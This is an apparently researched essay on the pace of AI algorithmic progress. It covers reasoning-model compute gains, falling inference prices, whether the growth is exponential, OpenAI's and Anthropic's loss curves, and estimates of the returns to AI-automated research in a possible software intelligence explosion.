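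They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the ratio was about 9×. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Estimates from three science and mathematics benchmarks, and from a similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models, ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

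Some of that gain comes from using more compute when the model answers. Ho and Berg separated the effect of training from that of longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly 3×. Even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. A reasoning model can therefore look very efficient in training compute and still cost much more per answer.

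The benefits were broad but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed almost no improvement. Reasoning helped a lot in competition mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward the model for correct ones, but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to contain easily checked tasks, so the average gain on benchmarks is probably larger than the average gain in ordinary work.

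The 10× estimate is also uncertain. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Their curve also leaves out improvements in pretraining over the same period, so they may have underestimated the gain from reasoning.

A single 10× jump doesn't establish an annual rate, and nobody has a long series of such measurements. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use after pretraining. For most model families, Ho and Berg found too few models to fit a curve, or no compute estimates. Anthropic's safety policy gives a rate of 3× a year for post-training, but Epoch AI's guide notes that this is an informal estimate with no reasoning behind it. The guide also lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, who found gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques. Those gains can't simply be multiplied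 together, because several techniques may fix the same weakness.

The measured gains are still far too small to explain the puzzle of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han's 44× multiplied by 10× for reasoning comes to about 440×. Including reasoning is generous, but DeepSeek did partly distil V3 from a version of its reasoning model R1. Mixture-of-experts designs, which OLMo 2 does not use, might multiply the gain by another 2 to 20, judging by the studies in the previous section. The total is then roughly 900× to 9,000×, which is more than a hundred times smaller than a million. Unless the gains from data and design grow enormously with scale, a rate of 10× a year cannot have held for the whole period. A rate of 3× to 4× a year would fit much better.

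### Five kinds of progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Steve Byrnes published in February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by separating the kinds of improvement that a single growth rate combines. Byrnes wrote it quickly and stresses that he has never trained a language model, so it is useful mainly for this separation and for the detailed replies from better-informed readers.

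| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The transformer, the Chinchilla balance, mixture-of-experts, better optimizers | Large gains from the first two, and less than 10× from everything else since 2018, about 30% a year |
| Longer context (how much text a model can take in at once) | Attention designs that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
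| Optimizations for particular hardware | Faster attention code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, or 3× over a later one |
| Data | Text by human experts, filtering, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| New abilities | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency |

Byrnes argues that hardware optimizations have a ceiling. Engineers can raise the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run uses and store numbers with fewer bits, but the share cannot exceed 100% and each number needs at least one bit. These gains therefore cannot keep multiplying tenfold every two years. Optimization work continues because each new chip or larger cluster creates new inefficiencies, but much of it only restores the efficiency lost in the change.

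One reader supplied figures that support the ceiling, although he meant them to criticize an earlier version that had allowed more for these optimizations. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46% in 2022, 38% to 55% in 2024, and 39% in 2025. The highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest, despite six years of constant engineering.

Byrnes uses the same point to question Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' peak speed. The company buys more chips, and communication delays between them cut the share to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5× gain from better software, but an outsider who counts the FLOP actually performed has already included it as growth in compute, so adding it to software progress would count it twice.

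Over seven years, 4× a year compounds to about 16,000×, which Byrnes considers absurd. Another reader objected that Amodei was describing the current rate and had not claimed that it held for all seven years. Byrnes doubts that progress has become much faster, since the easiest improvements should have come first. But the objection is a good one, because there are many more researchers now and the shift to reasoning came late in the period.

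Byrnes's estimate of less than 10× for the core algorithm relies heavily on the MIT-led experiments, which tested only a handful of changes. The reader who gave the chip figures listed more than a dozen techniques that the experiments had not covered, used in recent models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot. That reader estimates that one of them, an optimizer called Muon, gives a gain of about 2×. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments, replied that his team knew of these methods and considered them important, but had set out to explain progress only up to mid-2023. Byrnes's figure includes an allowance for newer methods, but it is a guess.

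The same reader pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained why. The reader took this as evidence of unpublished know-how, while Byrnes suggested that the difference came from data, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. The published facts are consistent with both explanations.

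The last category in the table is the weakest part of the scheme. As another reader pointed out, a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and the difference in compute is an efficiency gain in the usual sense. Ho and Berg measured this gain. But Byrnes has a point about tasks that no earlier model could do at any size, because the only way to get an old compute requirement for comparison is by extrapolating a curve far beyond the data.

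Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from better data. Only the total comes from actual costs, and he chose the last three factors to fit it. Dividing the total by the 6× for hardware still gives a software gain of 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. This is the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment, and it too describes progress at a low, fixed level of performance.

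### The price of a given score

All these figures describe the compute needed to train a model. The cost of using a finished model follows a separate curve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes the two because a company that wants AI to do its research must pay to run the models, and the number it can run depends on how much work each chip supports.

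*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

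That example is much faster than the average, and the rate varies widely between tasks. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast…* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

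The fall in price also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra until competitors match its performance. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. A reader of their article raised the possibility that AI companies are instead selling at a loss. But a steady subsidy would lower prices without making them fall faster. To explain much of a 13-fold yearly fall, the subsidy would have to grow enormously every year.

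### Hardware, margins and smaller models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in price. They combined benchmark results with the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and counted all the tokens each model used, since a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer. Among models that offered a better combination of price and score than any before them, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

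To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware costs. The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond and for a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The figure for competition is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open ones.

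| Part of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Remainder, credited to algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Hardware therefore accounts for only 15% to 21% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs drop 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is slightly slower. Using that figure, or the 49% a year in Epoch AI's newer data, makes little difference and leaves a remainder of between 3.1× and 3.6×.

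The remainder depends much more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, instead of only those that improved on earlier ones, the remainder fell to 1.9× on the mathematics test and disappeared on GPQA Diamond. They argue that many developers were aiming for something other than a low price for these particular scores, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the 3× describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical model.

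"Algorithms" here also includes better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, and Byrnes thinks distillation is the main cause. A reader objected that distillation should lower prices only once, when developers first adopt it, and that small models should then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better Claude into a student that needs only 40 billion to reach the same score. Each better teacher allows a smaller student, so the price of a fixed score can keep falling even if distillation itself doesn't improve. The reader agreed that this could happen.

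If Byrnes is right, the falling price of old capabilities depends on continued progress at the frontier, where models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and generate longer reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. At a constant cost per answer, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

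## Whether the growth is a steady exponential

Premise 2 is that software progress is exponential and will stay so. Most published growth rates cannot be used to test this, because the methods behind them assume exponential growth. Ho and colleagues, for example, wrote exponential growth into their equation, so they would have got a single yearly rate even if progress had stopped and restarted several times. Better tests compare curves of different shapes, or follow one company's models over several years.

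### Three histories of the same software

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor every year. Its logarithm then rises by the same amount each year, so its graph on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. The table compares a steady exponential with the slowing curve from the earlier forecasting example and an invented history with two large jumps.

| End of year | Steady: 3× every year | Slowing: each year's gain, in logarithms, is 20% smaller | Jumps: 27× in years 2 and 5 only |
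|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3× | 1× |
| 2 | 9× | 7× | 27× |
| 3 | 27× | 15× | 27× |
| 4 | 81× | 26× | 27× |
| 5 | 243× | 40× | 729× |
| 6 | 729× | 58× | 729× |

An analyst who measured progress only after three and six years would report growth of 3× a year for both the steady history and the one with two jumps. But in the history with jumps, the average doesn't predict the following year's growth, which depends on whether somebody makes another large discovery.

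The slowing history is also hard to recognize at first, because after three years it differs from the steady one by less than a factor of two, and estimates of efficiency are often wrong by more than that. After six years the difference reaches a factor of 13, which would be hard to miss. An S-curve is even harder to detect in time, because its early part is almost exactly exponential and contains very little information about the height of the plateau.

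### The limit for a fixed task

Any fixed task takes some minimum amount of computation, so efficiency gains on it must end. Mathematicians know roughly what that minimum is for a few problems. A program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing them two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs 8,977, so no future program of this kind can reduce the number by more than about 5%.

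Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to train a language model to a given level. Suppose that today's software needs 10²⁴ FLOP and the best possible software would need 10¹⁸. Software could then improve by at most a factor of a million, which would take less than 13 years at 3× a year and six years at 10×. Progress would probably slow well before reaching that limit, as the remaining savings became harder to find. Gains from individual sources, such as the filtering of web text that Patel and Han studied, would probably slow in the same way. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given benchmark score falls more slowly over time, although shrinking profit margins may explain part of the slowdown.

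Progress at the frontier could still be exponential, because the task there keeps changing. A more capable model needs more compute at first, which leaves new room to reduce that requirement. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves would then apply to software as well as hardware, provided that new curves keep coming steadily. For software alone to reach human level, the total possible efficiency gain must also exceed G, the factor by which efficiency must rise in the software-only forecast.

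### The change of slope in 2024

The capability index covers a short period, but steady exponential growth should appear in it as a straight line. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes, multiplying effective compute by the same factor each year adds the same number of points each year.

Epoch AI fitted one line to models that reason before answering and another to models that do not, using only models that set a record for their group. The ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained 6 points a year. The 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, gained 14 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

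On a logarithmic scale, a moderate change in slope means a very large change in the yearly growth factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and about 24 points apart on the current one. With this ratio and the paper's k of 0.168, a gain of 6 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 5× a year, and a gain of 14 points to about 40×. The conversion is crude because k comes from Llama models without reasoning training. Both growth factors also include growth in training compute. Still, it is hard to describe the whole period with one yearly factor.

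A curve that fits past scores well may predict badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight shapes on data not used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The shapes ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The researchers applied the test to the capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, WeirdML benchmark results, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

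Progress had sped up on all of these measures except WeirdML. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times steeper. But for each measure, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that one reason progress on it did not speed up is that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check automatically.

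### Breaks in the time-horizon data

METR at first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It added that progress might have sped up in 2024, though according to *METR Time Horizons* only six data points supported this. There was good statistical reason to dismiss the speedup as noise, but later models confirmed it, with doubling times of about 3.5 months.

Even with more data, the shape of the curve is debatable. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a straight line and a line that changes slope once to METR's results. The second line became more than seven times steeper in early 2024, yet the two lines fitted almost equally well. If that date is right, the change began several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

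The human working times behind these estimates are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The only untested problem is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

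The doubling time can be reliable even if models are not improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time. Models therefore need to improve much less to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their progress would seem to speed up as they moved from two-minute to half-hour tasks.

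### A lasting change or a temporary one

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the new slope, but Epoch AI notes that several related changes came within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer. Both methods were new, so companies could scale them up quickly from a small base. For this reason, Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suspects the acceleration is temporary. These methods are expensive to scale, so the early pace cannot last once they take up a large part of a company's budget.

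The records of individual companies partly support the view that each gained a single speed-up from the new methods. According to nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the change in 2024 was a change at OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The two companies thus sped up by similar amounts at different times, and the industry's best scores did not accelerate twice to reach four times the original rate. The Anthropic data are sparse, however, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's chart of the company's models as a jump followed by a smaller increase in slope.

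If this account is right, progress at the frontier will return to a slower rate unless another improvement replaces reinforcement learning as a source of rapid gains. The index had not shown a slowdown by mid-2026.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a different series: the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. He published it to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s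 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Under steady exponential growth, the loss should fall by less each year, not in a straight line or one that becomes steeper. By the simplified scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year. If the gap starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. A sevenfold faster fall means the logarithm of effective compute is growing at least seven times as fast as before. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now be growing by a factor of at least 2⁷, or 128, each year.

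That figure is so large partly because the earlier line is so flat. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.904 for GPT-4o. That drop of 0.086 is about as large as the whole decline along METR's first line, although GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost two years before the line ends. The early data therefore look more like a step followed by a plateau than a gentle slope, which agrees with Mowshowitz's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Averaged across METR's two lines, from 2022 to autumn 2026, loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, and the recent pace is only about three times that rate.

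The plateau may be partly an artefact of a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this change. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, but each one is harder, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. This would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

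The graph also plots losses by date, so it combines the effects of better software and more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show whether the models after February 2026 performed better for the compute used or were only larger. OpenAI has not published such a plot.

### Two years of work arriving together

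In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no lasting acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its training problems, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use computing power that had kept growing. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. That was long enough for one or more larger runs, since outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months.

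Under this reading, researchers may have made discoveries at a constant rate. Suppose they made the software 3× as efficient each year, but their company used none of the gains in pretraining for two years. The first model to include them all would be 9× as efficient as its predecessor, and an analyst would see a plateau followed by a sudden acceleration.

GPT-4.5 provides some evidence for gw's account. Mowshowitz notes that the model, released in February 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and attributes its low loss to its size. Part of the fall in loss after METR's break therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level it had already reached. Later models had much lower losses, however. gw presents the account as the one that other explanations must beat, not as certainly true. If it is right, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used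 up its backlog.

### What loss misses

Twelve days after OpenAI published its data, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. This suggests that part of the bend in OpenAI's curve comes from that company's own history. The two companies' loss values are not comparable, partly because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), which lowers its loss per token.

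Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores, 128.8 and 147.1, a gap nearly as large as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but their scores are 137.6 and 158.7. Someone who looked only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress in 2024 and 2025, when its models were improving faster on the index than before.

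In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply, but neither the Epoch index nor a similar one from METR bent upwards at the same time. In a research note of 5 December, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues suggest a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and both abilities raise benchmark scores. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If so, the straight line in the index since 2024 could be the sum of two irregular curves, with gains coming from reasoning at first and more from pretraining later. That would resemble Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, though with only two curves so far.

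Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Both statements bear on software more directly than either loss curve does. Outside estimates of those models' training compute had typically been too high, which would make the software gains look smaller than they were.

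Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 146.9 on the index. Every Claude model from 2026 in Epoch AI's September data scores at least 152. Most of them therefore did better than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute, within about a year. Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its capability even when it was new, so the comparison exaggerates the pace of the field. Kaplan's statements are good evidence that software gains have recently been large, but not that they have been steady, because he did not give compute figures for each model or a yearly rate.

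### How far ahead to extrapolate

The best argument for extrapolation is that the capability index has closely followed a straight line since late 2024. Epoch AI's line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 165 to 166 points for September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. For 1 January 2027 the line gives 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. That interval spans about nine months of progress and holds only if the trend stays straight.

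Extrapolations over longer periods have been much less accurate. If the line for non-reasoning models had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the line was off by almost 19 points after only 15 months. Epoch AI compared curves mainly by their predictions six months ahead, and never more than twelve months ahead, so even the best curve hasn't been shown to be accurate over the many years that some forecasts of human-level AI cover.

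The choice of trend matters even more for OpenAI's loss. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The remaining fall would take five or six months at the rate since February 2026, but about three years at the earlier rate.

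Past rates therefore justify forecasting only about a year ahead, with a wide margin of error, how software and compute together will improve performance on tasks like those in the benchmarks. They are weaker grounds for a forecast about software alone, because nobody has a comparable yearly series with the effect of compute removed. A longer forecast depends on new sources of improvement appearing about as often as they have since 2023. The 2024 change made progress faster than the old trend implied, but the next change could slow it, for example if reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep scaling and nothing equally productive replaces it.

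## What happens when AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research that finds new sources of improvement. Software progress could therefore accelerate before AI matches people in general, because the AI only has to be good at improving AI. Chips would improve more slowly this way, since somebody has to design, manufacture and install them, while a company can run better software on the chips it already owns.

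Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would follow if AI could do every task in AI research. A company could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Their discoveries would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would discover more. If this loop kept speeding up progress on fixed hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns work against it, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

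### Whether each doubling pays for the next

The outcome depends on the returns to software research, written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. Suppose also that past research adds up to 100 units.

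- If r is 2, efficiency doubles when the total reaches 141 units, which takes 41 units of new work. The next doubling comes at 200 units and takes another 59. That is 1.41 times as much work, but there are now twice as many researchers, so they finish in 71% of the time.
- If r is 1, the first doubling takes 100 units and the second takes 200. Twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time.
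- If r is 0.5, the total must quadruple each time, so the first doubling takes 300 units and the second takes 1,200. Twice as many researchers now have four times as much work and need twice as long.

The table applies this to a first doubling that takes six months, the pace Forethought considered reasonable for AI software in early 2025. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, which is the gain required in the earlier forecasting example.

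| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 511 years |
| 0.83 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 8.0 months | 9.2 months | 10.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 6 months | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | 5.2 months | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | 1.7 years |

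If r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible because any fixed task needs some minimum amount of computation, so r would have to fall at some point. When r is close to 1, its exact value makes little practical difference for years. At 1.07, growth technically explodes, but software reaches the 1,000-fold gain only 11 months sooner than it would at a constant growth rate.

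### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing two growth rates:

r = growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both grew 3× a year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If efficiency grew 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r would be 2.1. If it grew only 1.5× a year, the rate the same economists give for progress at small scale, r would be 0.37. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on how fast software is progressing, and estimates of that speed vary widely.

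Tadepalli compares his result with earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models. Eth and Davidson gave a range without a central value.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
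| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Dividing the growth rates is also valid only while efficiency grows steadily, and its growth has been very uneven since 2023.

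A more serious problem is that past researchers got more chips for experiments every year. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research effort is proportional to √(labour × compute). If the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 41%, and r would have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. Only the upper ends of some ranges in the table are that high.

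Forethought considers the fixed supply of computing power for experiments a major obstacle, but argues that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. In the formula above, usable compute would then grow along with labour, and the threshold for r would fall back to 1. The evidence of scale dependence is a reason to doubt that this would fully overcome the obstacle.

Training time is the other major obstacle Forethought identifies. A new model can take months to train, and AI researchers cannot benefit from it until it is ready. Here too, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. If software became eight times as efficient, a company could use a factor of four to build a more capable model and a factor of two to cut a four-month training run to two months. Each generation would gain less capability than it could have, but the company could train more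 generations a year.

Even if algorithms improved without end, a shortage of good data could hold capabilities back, a concern that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, among others. The objection is serious because Patel and Han found that most of the pretraining gain in their experiment came from data. Cunningham and colleagues reply that filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, but that companies can more easily increase the supply of post-training data, and AI could help produce it. For example, AI could design practice tasks for reinforcement learning, though researchers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

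### Capable enough and cheap enough

The calculation with r treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and the process slows to their pace. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining more AI labour.

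Each has its own version of r. For efficiency, the calculation is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The first number is the yearly growth of efficiency in logarithms, about 2.5×, and the second is the growth of research staff, about 2.4×. For capability it is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that came from software. The 1.31 comes from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The 0.39 reflects how hard it is to make up for too little work on one research task by doing more of another. The smaller this number is, the more easily AI can work around the tasks it cannot do.

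Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for these quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. The recent speed-up in time horizons therefore does little to make an explosion more likely in this model, because it raises capability, which was already high enough in most draws.

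Efficiency growth is also the most uncertain input. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth. Tadepalli's 0.92 combines four estimates, including one of 0.09 a year for the part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale. If that estimate alone were right, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade almost immediately.

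The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. But it makes an explosion look less likely by assuming that people always keep some of the tasks, and by treating AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely a cheaper way to do the same task.

### Many researchers at once

An explosion also depends on how well a company can divide research among many AI systems. Two researchers working in parallel may make the same discovery, and some experiments cannot start until others finish. Tadepalli models this by making the rate of progress proportional to research effort raised to a power λ, where λ is 1 with no duplication and less than 1 with some.

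A company that suddenly had 1,000 times as much research labour would progress 1,000 times as fast if λ were 1, but only 32 times as fast if it were 0.5 and eight times as fast if it were 0.3. Estimates of r from past growth already account for the duplicated work that occurred as laboratories roughly doubled their staff each year. But they aren't based on any 1,000-fold increase, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of the sudden jump in labour that Forethought expects when AI can do all the research.

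Faster researchers avoid some of this problem. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast does not duplicate anyone's work and can use each result in the next experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of help "serial labor acceleration". A 4× acceleration means that AI helps a company as much as if its staff, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. AI systems can add speed as well as copies, but a training run takes just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

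### METR's assessment of Anthropic

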